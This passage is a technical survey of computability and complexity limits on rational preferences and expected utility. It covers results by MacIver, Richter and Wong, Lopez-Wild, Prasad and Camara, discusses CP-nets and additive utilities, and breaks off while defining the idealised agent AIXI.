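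The program needs to read only a few more digits to confirm a smaller difference in expected utility. If it reads every probability to within e, it can calculate the difference to within 3.2e, so it detects a difference of g once e is below g/6.4. Detecting a difference of a millionth takes about 23 binary digits of each probability, and each halving of the difference takes one more. An agent that has to estimate the probabilities from repeated draws needs far more data, because the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. Detecting a difference of a millionth then takes on the order of a trillion draws.

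### MacIver's physical argument

MacIver applies similar reasoning to physical agents in *Physical and Topological Limitations to Rational Choice*. An agent's ranking can be written as a function of two lotteries that equals 1 if the first is better, −1 if the second is better, and 0 if they tie. A physical agent chooses after finitely many observations, each with some margin of error, so a small enough change in the lotteries cannot affect its answer. The function is therefore continuous, and a continuous function on a connected set cannot jump between these three values, so it is constant. The constant is 0 because every lottery ties with itself. MacIver concludes that the only complete and transitive ranking a physical agent can express is total indifference. This would hold even for an agent that instantly knew every logical consequence of its observations.

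Without the ties, the pairs of lotteries fall into two separate regions, and the agent can give a different answer in each. MacIver sees three problems with excluding ties. The agent would have to know in advance that it will never face a tie, but someone could always offer it a choice between two copies of the same lottery. The continuity axiom relies on ties. And the precision the agent needs grows without limit as a pair approaches a tie.

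The argument is correct for an agent that must always stop and give the correct one of three answers, but it is less convincing as an objection to utility theory in general. The agent with β = 0.6 can find the better lottery in every comparison that is not a tie, and no other value of β fits all those choices. Its choices therefore determine one ranking, even though it cannot settle the ties. The argument also does not cover lotteries whose probabilities are written out, because an agent that reads "20 per cent" on a ticket can do exact arithmetic with that figure.

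MacIver's *Three key problems with Von-Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theory* (2022) accepts that the theory can be useful but objects to it as a model of a general-purpose agent.

MacIver would prefer to replace the three answers with the probability of choosing the first lottery, since a probability can vary continuously. In the example above, the agent might choose p with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(0.5 − t)/0.01)). This is about 95 per cent at t = 0.47 and exactly 50 per cent at t = 0.5. A program can approximate this probability for every t without determining whether the lotteries tie.

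### Computable preferences over bundles of goods

*Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand* (Richter and Wong, 1996) answers the question of whether an algorithm can compute a utility function for a consumer whenever an algorithm can confirm the consumer's strict preferences between bundles of goods.

A bundle is a list of quantities, such as 2 kilograms of rice and √2 litres of milk. Richter and Wong allow only computable quantities. Each has a code, the number of a program that approximates it, so people can communicate quantities with a countable vocabulary. If a strict preference ranks x above y, it must not rank y above x, and it must rank any third bundle below x or above y (or both). These conditions give a complete and transitive ranking that allows ties. The preference is computable if an algorithm that receives the codes of x and y returns 1 exactly when x is better. If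 x is not better, the algorithm may run forever.

Richter and Wong proved that a strict preference is computable in this sense exactly when some computable utility function represents it. One direction is easy to prove, because given a computable utility function, a program can approximate the utilities of both bundles until it finds a gap between them.

The other direction is harder because the usual construction of a utility function, which goes back to Georg Cantor, requires knowing which bundles tie. It goes through a list of bundles and gives each one a number that fits its place among the earlier ones. A bundle that ties with an earlier one must get the same number, but in general no algorithm can recognise the tie. Richter and Wong therefore use only strict preferences. They choose a sequence of bundles with fractional quantities and match it with the fractions between 0 and 1, so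 that better bundles get higher fractions. The utility of any bundle x is the greatest lower bound of the fractions for the chosen bundles better than x. A program can approximate this utility from both sides, because each chosen bundle it finds to be better than x gives an upper limit, and each one it finds to be worse gives a lower limit.

The theorem derives the continuity of preferences from computability instead of assuming it. An algorithm that confirms a strict preference has read only a finite amount of information about the two bundles, so the preference must also hold for all sufficiently close bundles. The same reasoning applies to the ruin-averse agent, who first minimises the chance of c. This agent prefers (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), but would reverse that preference if the first lottery's chance of c rose by a billionth. With real probabilities, no algorithm can confirm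 that the two chances of c are equal, so the agent's strict preferences are not even semidecidable. For rational lotteries, a program can decide all of them.

Choices can also be computable without coming from a computable utility function. Economists test whether a consumer's purchases satisfy the strong axiom of revealed preference. Buying x when y was affordable reveals that the consumer prefers x to y, and the axiom forbids cycles of these preferences. Richter and Wong proved that if purchases from finitely many computable budgets exhaust each budget and satisfy the axiom, they fit a computable utility function.

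This fails when there are infinitely many budgets. Richter and Wong give a counterexample based on a computable purchasing rule from a 1971 paper by Leonid Hurwicz and Richter. A consumer following this rule reveals a preference for the bundle x = (1, 0) over some bundle y, and for y over every member of a sequence of bundles that approaches x. Any utility function for this consumer would have to be discontinuous at x, so it could not be computable.

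A computable utility function does not guarantee a computable best choice. Richter and Wong cite Georg Kreisel's examples of computable functions that have no computable maximum point on a budget set. They prove that this cannot happen if a mix of two bundles is never worse than both of them.

### A counterexample to Debreu's theorem

*Computable preference and utility* cites a 1991 paper by Douglas Bridges and Fred Richman, *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem on the existence of a utility function*, whose title seems to conflict with Richter and Wong's theorem. ("Recursive" is an older word for "computable".) Debreu's theorem guarantees a utility function for continuous rankings of many kinds of options. Richter and Wong proved a computable version for one kind, bundles of goods, and their version requires a single algorithm that confirms every strict preference. A computable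 ranking without a computable utility function must therefore involve a different set of options or a weaker notion of computability.

The requirement of a single algorithm matters even when there is only one good. Suppose a consumer usually prefers more of the good, but the consumer's utility between n and n + 1 units depends on whether the nth program halts. If the program does not halt, utility rises steadily from n to n + 1. If it halts, utility rises to n + 2/3 at n + 1/3 units, falls to n + 1/3 at n + 2/3 units, and then rises to n + 1.

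For any fixed quantity d, one algorithm lists the quantities that are better than d and another lists those that are worse. Each algorithm needs at most one fact about one program, which we can write into it. But no single algorithm works for every d, because it would have to determine for every n whether n + 1/3 is better than n + 2/3, and that would solve the halting problem. A computable utility function would determine the same comparisons, so this consumer doesn't have one. A definition that requires only a separate algorithm for each option is therefore too weak for a computable version of Debreu's theorem.

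### A computable version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem

Lopez-Wild proved a similar theorem for lotteries in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, a 2024 preprint published in *Synthese* in 2025. The theorem covers infinite sets of outcomes, such as all sums of money, and every probability distribution over them.

The outcomes must form a computable Polish space. This is a set with a notion of distance, no missing limit points, and a numbered list of special points that come arbitrarily close to every point. An algorithm must be able to approximate the distance between any two special points. The real line is an example, with the rational numbers as its special points. When the outcomes form such a space, so do the lotteries. The special points are then the simple lotteries, which assign rational probabilities to finitely many special outcomes and zero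 probability to everything else. With three outcomes, these are the rational lotteries in the triangle.

Lopez-Wild calls a preference relation computable continuous if it meets two conditions.

- For every lottery, the set of strictly better lotteries and the set of strictly worse lotteries are open, which means that any lottery in the set remains there after a small enough change.
- A single algorithm takes any simple lottery d and lists balls that together cover exactly the lotteries that are better than d. Another does the same for the lotteries that are worse than d. A ball contains all the lotteries within some distance of a simple lottery, and that distance is a fraction.

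For the agent with β = 0.6, let d be an even chance of a and c. The lotteries better than d fill the part of the triangle where the chance of a plus 0.6 times the chance of b is greater than 0.5. A program can list smaller and smaller discs inside this region that together cover it, and can do the same for the lotteries worse than d. Lotteries that tie with d lie on the boundary between the two regions, so no disc on either list contains one.

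By the theorem, if a computable continuous relation is complete and transitive and satisfies independence and a weak form of the continuity axiom, then a computable utility function represents it by expected utility. Any other computable utility function that represents the relation this way differs only by a computable change of zero and unit.

The classical proof shows only that β exists, and finding it by repeatedly halving an interval can fail if the agent can only confirm strict preferences. If β = 0.75, the second question would be whether b is better or worse than a 75 per cent chance of a, and the agent would never answer because it is indifferent between them.

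Lopez-Wild's proof does not require any particular comparison to finish. It uses two simple lotteries, R and S, with S strictly better, and gives R the value 0 and S the value 1. For any fraction r between 0 and 1, the mix that puts weight r on S and the rest on R has value r. This mix is also a simple lottery, so one algorithm can list all the simple lotteries worse than it, which have values below r, and another can list all those better than it, which have values above r.

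Mixing can also be used to test for values outside this range. A lottery D has a value below −1/2 exactly when a mix with weight 2/3 on D and 1/3 on S is worse than R. It has a value above 2 exactly when an equal mix of D and R is better than S.

These lists also give the value of any other lottery P. If the value of P is below r, some simple lottery has a value between the two, and the search eventually finds one and confirms that it is better than P. If the value of P is above r, the search similarly finds a simple lottery between the two and confirms that it is worse than P. The program can therefore confirm every correct upper and lower limit on the value of P, which is enough to approximate it. The utility of an outcome is the value of getting it for certain.

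We can narrow down β by repeatedly dividing an interval into thirds. If β lies between 0 and 1, we run two searches side by side, one to confirm that b is better than a 1/3 chance of a, and the other to confirm that b is worse than a 2/3 chance of a. At least one of these statements is true, so at least one search will stop. Whichever stops first lets us discard a third of the interval. Locating β to within a thousandth takes eighteen rounds, compared with ten questions by halving, but a tie cannot prevent a round from finishing.

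With three outcomes, the theorem covers only agents with a computable β and agents that are indifferent between all lotteries. These are the same agents whose preferences over rational lotteries are decidable, so allowing real probabilities excludes none of them and only makes ties undecidable.

Lopez-Wild also takes the proof to show that one can compute a utility function from access to the agent's preferences alone. This needs a qualification, because the method begins with two lotteries R and S that the agent does not rank equally. If the agent is indifferent between all lotteries, the utility function is constant and easy to compute, but a search for such a pair never ends and never establishes that none exists.

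### Bounded utilities and the converse

The theorem covers only agents with bounded utility functions. An agent who maximises expected money prefers $1 for certain to nothing. If its preferences were continuous in Lopez-Wild's sense, it would also prefer $1 to every lottery close enough to getting nothing. A one-in-a-million chance of $1 trillion is very close to getting nothing, because the two distributions differ by only a millionth of probability, but its expected value is $1 million. We can make the chance as small as we like and still choose a prize large enough that the agent prefers the lottery to $1, so its preferences are not continuous. A program that reads approximations to a lottery can never rule out a tiny chance of a prize large enough to change the ranking.

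Lopez-Wild proved a partial converse. If a computable utility function is defined on a computably compact set of outcomes, then ranking lotteries by expected utility gives a computable continuous relation. A set is computably compact if an algorithm can take any computable list of open regions that together cover the set and find a finite initial part of the list that already covers it. The interval from 0 to 1 is computably compact, but the whole real line is not, because finitely many intervals of fixed length cannot cover it.

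The preprint leaves open whether the converse holds without compactness. It cannot hold for every computable utility function, since ranking lotteries over the real line by expected money gives a discontinuous relation. But the proof uses compactness only to find a bound on the utility function. Given that bound, it relies on a result by Mathieu Hoyrup and Cristóbal Rojas that a program can approximate expected utilities from approximations to the lotteries. Every bounded function has a whole-number bound, and every whole number is computable, so the same proof works for any bounded computable utility function. Boundedness therefore appears to be the right condition, and combining this version of the converse with the main theorem gives a full equivalence.

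Leonard Savage's theory derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, and a further question is whether it has a computable version. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Qualitative Probability* addresses the part about beliefs, where the aim is to compute numerical probabilities from judgements that one event is more likely than another.

### Inability to compare

In classical logic, an agent with a complete ranking who prefers neither of two lotteries is indifferent between them. Constructive mathematics does not allow this inference as easily, because it accepts "A or B" only when there is a way to establish one of the two. It therefore does not assume that every statement is either true or false. *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (Prasad, 2023) develops a version of expected utility that follows these rules and distinguishes inability to compare from indifference.

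Prasad's lotteries depend on an unknown quantity x, which the agent can observe only to within some range. Suppose x is the chance that a machine works, and a lottery yields a if it works and c if it does not. The agent with β = 0.6 compares this lottery with getting b for certain. It can assert that the lottery is better if it knows that x's range is entirely above 0.6, and that b is better if the range is entirely below 0.6.

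When x is exactly 0.6, the options are equally good in classical theory, but in Prasad's theory the agent cannot compare them, because every range around 0.6, however narrow, contains smaller ranges where the lottery is better and others where b is better. The agent is indifferent over a range only if neither option is better anywhere in it. For example, the agent is indifferent between the lottery and a second one that gives a whenever the same machine works and c otherwise, because the two are equally good for every x.

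The agent can never assert that two lotteries are incomparable, because a narrower observation might reveal that one is better. This differs from the incomplete preferences of an agent whose several utility functions disagree, because more information about the lotteries would not help that agent.

Under the rules of constructive reasoning, the usual expected-utility theorem fails. Prasad constructs preferences that satisfy versions of the usual axioms but that no continuous expected-utility function represents. The difficulty comes from values of x at which no two lotteries are comparable. In classical theory, it would follow that the agent is indifferent between all lotteries there, but that inference is not valid constructively.

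Prasad restores the theorem by adding a condition called minimal comparability. Around every value of x, the agent must be able to assert either that some lottery is better than another or that all lotteries are equally good. Lopez-Wild's method also has to start with such a pair or the knowledge that none exists. The pair may differ between ranges of x, and the local utility functions may then not combine into a single function for all x. A slightly stronger condition prevents this. Alternatively, one can assume that every statement about preferences is true or false. The classical theorem then holds, and the agent can compare any two lotteries.

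### Fair lotteries over the whole numbers

All the lotteries in Lopez-Wild's theorem are countably additive, which means that the probability that at least one event in an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. The statistician Bruno de Finetti thought this requirement was too strict for rational beliefs, because it rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. Each number would need the same probability, and the total would be infinite if that probability were positive and 0 if it were 0. De Finetti required only finite additivity, which applies the rule to finitely many events, so each number can have probability 0 while the whole set has probability 1.

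Lopez-Wild (2026) argues that computability settles the dispute in favour of countable additivity. The central result is that, if a countable collection of events generates all the others, every computable probability assignment that is finitely additive is also countably additive.

The proof again relies on continuity. A program that computes the probability of a set of whole numbers receives an endless list of facts about the set, such as that it contains 1 or that it lies within a certain larger set. Suppose the set contains every whole number, and the program receives its members one at a time. The correct probability is 1, so the program must eventually output a fraction close to 1. By then it has received only some of the members, say the numbers from 1 to 1,000. The set containing only those numbers fits the same facts but has probability 0, so the program would output the wrong probability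 for that set.

Lopez-Wild concludes that rational agents with limited computing power cannot have beliefs that are only finitely additive, and that no norm should require what they cannot do. The result depends on how the program receives the sets. Lopez-Wild defends the choice of facts as the most common way to define closeness for ordered collections, and shows that the main alternative gives the same result.

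As with lotteries with rational probabilities, the answer depends on the form of the input. Suppose an agent considers only finite sets of whole numbers and sets that leave out finitely many. Each set can be described by a finite list and a mark that shows whether the list gives the members or the omissions. The fair lottery assigns 0 to the finite sets and 1 to the others, so a program can find the probability by reading the mark. This assignment is finitely additive but not countably additive. It is consistent with Lopez-Wild's theorem, because no program can work out the mark from an endless list of facts about the set. But an agent with limited computing power can hold such beliefs about events that it can describe in full.

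## Preferences with short descriptions that are expensive to evaluate

An algorithm that settles every comparison may still be too slow to use. Complexity theorists usually count an algorithm as fast enough if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. At a million steps per second, an algorithm that takes m² steps finishes in under four milliseconds for m = 60, while one that takes 2^m steps needs more than 36,000 years. Some preferences that can be described on a single page seem to require the slower kind of algorithm.

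### Outcomes with many attributes

Outcomes often combine many features. A flat, for example, may or may not have a balcony or a lift. With m yes-or-no features, there are 2^m possible outcomes, so 30 features give 1,073,741,824. Each outcome can have its own utility, so an expected-utility ranking can take more than a billion numbers to describe.

An additive utility function takes only 30 weights, one for each attribute. The utility of a flat is the sum of the weights of the attributes it has. Expected utility is just as simple to calculate, because it is the sum of each weight multiplied by the probability of its attribute.

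The price is that attributes cannot interact. Suppose a diner likes red wine with meat and white wine with fish. Under an additive utility function, replacing white wine with red changes the total by the same amount whatever the food, so it cannot be an improvement with meat and a loss with fish. Additivity requires that

u(meat, red) + u(fish, white) = u(meat, white) + u(fish, red).

Halving both sides gives the expected utilities of two lotteries: an even chance of meat with red wine or fish with white, and an even chance of meat with white or fish with red. The wine suits the food in every outcome of the first lottery and in no outcome of the second. But both give a 50 per cent chance of meat and a 50 per cent chance of red wine, so an additive agent is indifferent between them.

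### Generalised additive utilities

A generalised additive utility function allows some interactions between attributes. It puts the attributes into small groups, which may overlap, and gives each group a table with a number for every combination of its attributes' values. An outcome's utility is the sum of its entries in these tables.

For the diner, one table could list utilities for food and wine, with 5 for meat with red, 4 for fish with white, 2 for meat with white, and 0 for fish with red. Another could list utilities for wine and cheese, with 3 for cheese after red wine, 1 for cheese after white, and 0 for no cheese. Meat with red wine and cheese then has utility 5 + 3 = 8, and fish with white wine and cheese has utility 4 + 1 = 5. Without cheese, the lottery over good matches has expected utility 4.5, and the lottery over bad matches has 1.

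Peter Fishburn studied functions of this kind in 1967. An agent with such a function is indifferent between two lotteries that give the same probability to every combination within each group, even if the probabilities of combinations across groups differ. In *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2005) studied how to elicit the functions' values from a user.

If 30 attributes form a chain in which each interacts only with its neighbours, 29 tables with four entries each are enough, or 116 numbers in total. If every pair of attributes interacts, there are 435 tables and 1,740 numbers. Any utility function has this form if one group may contain all 30 attributes, but that group's table then has about a billion entries.

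Comparing two outcomes is easy because it only requires looking up one entry in each table for each outcome, but finding the best outcome may be harder. For the diner, we can fix the wine and then choose the food and the cheese separately. With red wine, the total is at most 5 + 3 = 8, and with white it is at most 4 + 1 = 5, so the best meal has red wine. The same method works along a chain of any length, because each step considers only one attribute and its neighbour.

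Finding the best outcome can become hard when many pairs of attributes interact. Suppose each attribute is a statement that can be true or false, and each table gives 1 if a condition such as "v₁ or not v₂" holds and 0 if it does not. The utility of an outcome is then the number of conditions it meets. Finding the outcome that meets the most conditions is called MAX 2-SAT. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-hard problems.

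### CP-nets

People often find it easier to state preferences than to give numbers. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, is a list of such statements. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives the example of preferring red wine with meat and white wine with fish, other things being equal. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) gives the language a formal meaning and shows how to use the network's structure to compare outcomes and find the best one.

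"Other things being equal" means that a statement about wine compares only meals that are otherwise identical. To compare meals that differ in more than one attribute, we look for a chain of improvements that each change one attribute. If the diner also prefers meat to fish, the chain runs from fish with red wine to fish with white, then to meat with white, then to meat with red. In this example, the statements rank all four meals.

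Chains can take detours. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) contains an example with four yes-or-no attributes, A, B, C and D. The agent prefers to have A and prefers to have B. It prefers to have C if it has both A and B or neither, and to be without C otherwise. It prefers to have D exactly when it has C. Write 1 for having an attribute and 0 for lacking it, in the order ABCD. Is 1101 better than 0000? The following chain shows that it is:

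0000 → 0010 → 0011 → 1011 → 1001 → 1101.

C is absent from the first and last outcomes, but the agent has to gain it and then lose it, because gaining D is an improvement only when C is present. A program that changed only the attributes that differ between those two outcomes would miss this chain.

To find the best outcome in this example, we give A and B their preferred values, then choose the preferred value of C given A and B, and of D given C. The result is 1111. This method works for every acyclic CP-net, meaning one in which no attribute depends on itself through a chain of other attributes, and it takes time proportional to the size of the net. But comparing two given outcomes is NP-hard even for acyclic nets, although some special cases are tractable.

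A fast algorithm can determine whether a chain of improvements leads from one outcome to another if each yes-or-no attribute in the net depends on at most one other, without cycles. An attribute that depends on nothing can improve only once. One that depends on it can improve at most twice, once before that change and once after, and the next can improve at most three times. A chain for 30 attributes therefore has at most 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 steps. When attributes depend on several others, these limits add up, and the bound on chain length can grow exponentially.

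Some preferences depend on each other in a cycle. Suppose someone wants a jacket that matches their trousers but trousers that contrast with their jacket, and both come in black or white. Starting with both black, they change to white trousers for contrast, then to a white jacket for a match, then to black trousers and finally to a black jacket. Each change is an improvement, yet they end where they began, so the two preferences are inconsistent.

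Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, proved that comparing two outcomes in a general CP-net and checking a net for consistency are both PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes all of NP. The proof uses STRIPS, a planning language in which an action changes some facts and is available only when certain other facts hold. Similarly, changing one attribute in a CP-net counts as an improvement only when other attributes have the right values. Whether a plan reaches a goal therefore translates into whether a chain of improving changes reaches an outcome.

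CP-nets rank only sure outcomes. One way to extend them to lotteries is to prefer p to q when every utility function that fits the net's preference statements gives p the higher expected utility. Incomplete preferences can be represented by a set of utility functions in this way. In a consistent net, all these functions rank one sure outcome above another exactly when a chain of improvements leads from the second to the first, so comparing lotteries is at least as hard as comparing sure outcomes.

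### Lotteries with short descriptions

Expected-utility comparisons can be hard even if there are only two prizes. A lottery over 2^30 outcomes is too long to list, but a short set of instructions can describe one. For example, a lottery can be defined by a logical formula F with m variables, each set to true or false by a fair coin toss. The lottery gives prize a, with utility 1, if F is true, and prize c, with utility 0, otherwise.

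Suppose F is "(v₁ or v₂) and (not v₁ or v₃)". If v₁ is true, v₃ must be true and v₂ can be either. If v₁ is false, v₂ must be true and v₃ can be either. Four of the eight combinations make F true, so the expected utility is 4/8. In general, the expected utility is N/2^m, where N is the number of combinations that make F true.

An algorithm that could compare this lottery with a plain k/2^m chance of a would reveal whether N is at least k. Repeatedly halving the range of possible values would determine N exactly in m + 1 comparisons, or 31 for a formula with 30 variables. If comparisons took polynomial time, counting would too. Counting is at least as hard as finding out whether a formula has any solution, which is NP-hard. Counting can also be hard when finding a solution is easy. For formulas like the one above, with two variables in each bracket, a fast algorithm finds a solution if there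 is one, but Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the solutions is as hard as counting the solutions of any formula.

The same result holds if a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates describes the lottery, because such a circuit can compute F. It also holds for a Bayesian network, which gives the probability of each variable given the values of a few others. In the network for F, each coin is a variable that is true with probability 1/2, each gate is a variable determined by its inputs, and the last gate determines the prize.

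The difficulty can also come from the utility function instead of the lottery. Let m independent coin tosses decide the m attributes of an outcome, and let the utility be 1 if F is true of the outcome and 0 otherwise. A program can quickly find the utility of any single outcome, but the expected utility is again N/2^m. If the utility function is generalised additive with small groups, a program can avoid this difficulty by averaging each table separately and adding the averages.

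Estimation is much easier than exact comparison. Simulating the lottery 10,000 times gives N/2^m to within about one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. Only close comparisons, such as whether N is 0 or 1, remain infeasible.

### Tractable choice and choice bracketing

In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) gives an example of a lottery that is hard to evaluate because of how it is described. A holding company tells an investor that profits will be high if a certain travelling salesman problem has a route of a given length, and low otherwise. Camara excludes such cases by requiring every lottery's description to list all its payoffs and probabilities. Choice can still be hard, because an agent often has to make many decisions together.

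An investor may choose among thousands of shares, and a shopper among hundreds of products. Camara models an outcome as a list of n amounts between 0 and 1, one for each decision. For each decision, the agent chooses from a short list of lotteries over the amount. All the lotteries depend on the same random event, so their payoffs can be correlated. Camara calls the set of possible combinations a product menu. With two options for each of 30 decisions, a list of 60 lotteries describes more than a billion combinations.

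Camara calls choices rational if they maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function, and tractable if one algorithm produces them for every menu in time polynomial in n, the length of the menu's description. Tractability is a weak requirement on the agent, since an algorithm that takes n^100 steps meets it but would be useless in practice.

Comparing two lotteries in this model is easy if the utility of each outcome is easy to compute. Camara notes that choosing from a list of three is also easy, because the agent can compute all three expected utilities. The preference relation itself is therefore easy to evaluate, but it is hard to find the best of a billion lotteries without examining them all.

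Suppose an agent can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, so its utility is the largest of the n amounts. A single coin is flipped, and for each of two fruits the agent can choose to receive a piece on heads or on tails. Choosing heads for one fruit and tails for the other guarantees it a piece, while choosing heads for both gives it only an even chance of getting any. An agent that considers each fruit separately is indifferent between heads and tails, and may choose heads for both.

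With more fruits, hedging becomes MAX 2-SAT. Each condition in a list has two variables, and the random event selects one of the conditions, each with equal probability. Each variable corresponds to a fruit, and the agent chooses between two options for that fruit. One gives the fruit if making the variable true meets the selected condition, and the other gives it if making the variable false does. The agent gets fruit whenever at least one of its choices meets the condition, so its expected utility is the fraction of conditions its choices meet. For the four conditions "v₁ or v₂", "v₁ or not v₂", "not v₁ or v₂" and "not v₁ or not v₂", every combination of choices meets exactly three, so the best expected utility is 3/4. An algorithm that always made the best choice in polynomial time would also solve MAX 2-SAT in polynomial time, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

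Camara's first theorem extends this to every symmetric utility function, meaning one that does not depend on which decision produced which amount. If P ≠ NP, an agent whose choices are rational, tractable and symmetric must have an additive utility function. If a symmetric function is not additive, some amounts s and t violate the equation

u(s, s, …) + u(t, t, …) = u(s, t, …) + u(t, s, …),

with the other amounts held fixed. This has the same form as the equation for food and wine. Camara's proof uses any such violation to build menus whose best choices solve MAX 2-SAT or the corresponding problem of meeting as few conditions as possible.

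An agent with an additive utility function can make each decision as if the others did not exist, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. For an investor who cares only about total income, additivity implies risk neutrality. If such an investor were risk-averse, maximising expected utility exactly on every product menu would require solving NP-hard problems. These problems have no polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ NP, and Camara cites a 2018 poll in which 88 per cent of theoretical computer scientists believed that P ≠ NP.

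Without symmetry, more utility functions are tractable. Camara's example is a consumer who chooses where to live and then how much petrol, how many snow boots and how many swimsuits to buy. Every purchase depends on the location, but the purchases do not otherwise affect one another. The consumer can plan the best purchases for each location separately and then choose the location with the best plan. We used the same method for the diner, with wine in place of location. Camara calls the general version dynamic choice bracketing.

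Camara measures how much interaction dynamic choice bracketing can handle using a graph with a point for each decision and a line between any two decisions whose contributions to utility cannot be separated. The graph's Hadwiger number is the largest number of points, all joined to one another, that can be left after deleting points and merging neighbouring ones. It is 2 for the consumer, however many products there are, and n if all n decisions interact. Camara proved that rational and tractable choice requires the Hadwiger number to grow no faster than the logarithm of n. Conversely, when this condition holds and the utilities are easy to compute, dynamic choice bracketing finds the best choice from any product menu.

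The proof that the condition is necessary relies on the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula has a solution when each of its conditions has three parts. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time, even with a stored hint of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the formula. Camara does not know whether the theorem requires an assumption this strong.

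### Doing better by violating the axioms

Suppose an agent wants to maximise the expected square root of its total income. This objective is symmetric but not additive, so maximising it exactly is intractable. The agent could still satisfy the expected utility axioms by maximising a different, tractable utility function, but Camara shows that this can make the expected square root of its total income much lower.

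Suppose an agent faces 100 decisions and there are 102 equally likely states. For decision i, it can take an option that pays 1 in each of the last two states, or one that pays 1 only in state i. An agent that brackets narrowly and prefers more to less always takes the first option, because it is twice as likely to pay. Its total payoff is then 100 in two states and 0 in the others, so the expected square root of the total is 10 × 2/102, or about 0.20. Always taking the second option gives a total of 1 in each of 100 states, with an expected square root of about 0.98. With 10,000 decisions, an agent that brackets narrowly gets only about 2 per cent of the best possible value.

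A greedy algorithm does much better. It makes the decisions in order, each time picking the option that most improves the objective given its earlier choices, assuming all later decisions will pay nothing. In the example with 100 decisions, it takes the first option once. After that, another payment in the last two states would add less than a payment in a state where the agent has nothing, so it takes the second option 99 times. The result is 101/102, or about 0.99, the best possible.

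Camara proved that the greedy algorithm achieves at least half of the best value on every product menu when the objective never falls as amounts rise and has diminishing returns. For many such objectives, including the square root of total income, no tractable choice rule that satisfies the axioms can guarantee any fixed positive fraction of the best value as the number of decisions grows. This result assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm solves 3-SAT, even with a stored hint of polynomial length. The greedy algorithm runs in polynomial time but violates continuity, because earlier decisions take absolute priority over later ones.

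The agent can get this guarantee without ever doing worse than a given rational and tractable rule. It computes both the choice that rule would make and the greedy choice, then takes whichever has the higher expected value under its true objective. No single utility function explains its behaviour, because the rule it follows changes from menu to menu.

Narrow bracketing has no guarantee on the worst menus, but it may do well on those an agent usually meets. In *Tractable Choice* (2023), Camara considers an algorithm that solves 99 per cent of problems in a minute but needs a year for the rest. A sensible agent might stop it after a minute and accept a worse choice in the remaining cases. Camara accepts that this may be reasonable, but points out that it is not rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. On this view, the objection to worst-case analysis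 is an objection to the definition of rationality. That seems right for Camara's first theorem, which is about exact maximisation. But the comparison with the greedy algorithm is also based on worst cases, and the greedy algorithm's advantage could be smaller under a different measure of performance.

### Whether purchases can reveal a hard preference

Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010), in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with Camara's. They studied consumers who buy bundles of goods within a budget. Maximising a given utility function can be NP-hard here, for example when the goods are indivisible and the consumer must find the most valuable combination they can afford. This might suggest that real consumers cannot be maximising utility.

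Echenique and colleagues proved that no set of purchase data can support this inference. If a finite list of purchases is consistent with maximising some utility function, it is also consistent with maximising a utility function that an algorithm can maximise in strongly polynomial time, where the number of arithmetic steps depends on how many quantities the problem contains and not on how large they are. They conclude that computational limits have no empirical consequences for consumer theory.

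The two results are compatible because they start from different information about choices. Echenique and colleagues start from finitely many observed purchases, which usually fit many utility functions, and show that at least one of these functions is easy to maximise. At unobserved budgets, that function may predict different purchases than the others do. Camara starts from a rule that covers every menu, including every choice between two lotteries. Those choices determine the utility function completely, apart from its zero and unit, so no easier function can replace it.

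Finite data would not reveal intractability in Camara's setting either, because an algorithm can store the best choices for any finite list of menus and use some quick rule for the rest. Camara's theorems instead restrict extrapolation from such data. An economist may find that a few dozen of an investor's choices between simple gambles fit a risk-averse utility function of total income. If the economist then uses that function to predict the investor's choices among thousands of shares, the economist assumes the investor can solve problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

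## Idealised agents defined by uncomputable comparisons

AIXI is an idealised agent meant to act well in any environment that a program could simulate. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. One formula specifies its preferences in every situation, but no program can evaluate that formula or make all of AIXI's choices, however long it runs. The difficulty comes mostly from AIXI's probabilities, because its utility function is only a sum of rewards.

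### How AIXI ranks actions

In each cycle, AIXI takes one of finitely many actions and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The actions and percepts so far make up the history. A policy assigns an action to every possible history, and an environment specifies the probability of each percept, given the history and the latest action.

AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it averages over all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The average is the universal mixture ξ:

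ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions),

where the sum runs over the environments ν. The weight w(ν) is usually 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so each extra bit halves the weight.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives an example with two environments in which the first action decides everything. In one, going left leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and going right leads to "hell", where the reward is always 0. In the other, the directions are reversed. Suppose the shortest programs for these environments have 10 and 12 bits. If these were the only environments, AIXI would consider the first four times as likely as the second. It would go left, expecting an average reward of 0.8 per cycle, compared with 0.2 from going right.

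The value of a policy is its expected total reward under ξ, where each later cycle counts for less so that the total is finite. Let V*(h, a) be the highest value that any policy can achieve after history h if the next action is a. AIXI's preferences between actions are then

a ⪰ b if and only if V*(h, a) ≥ V*(h, b),

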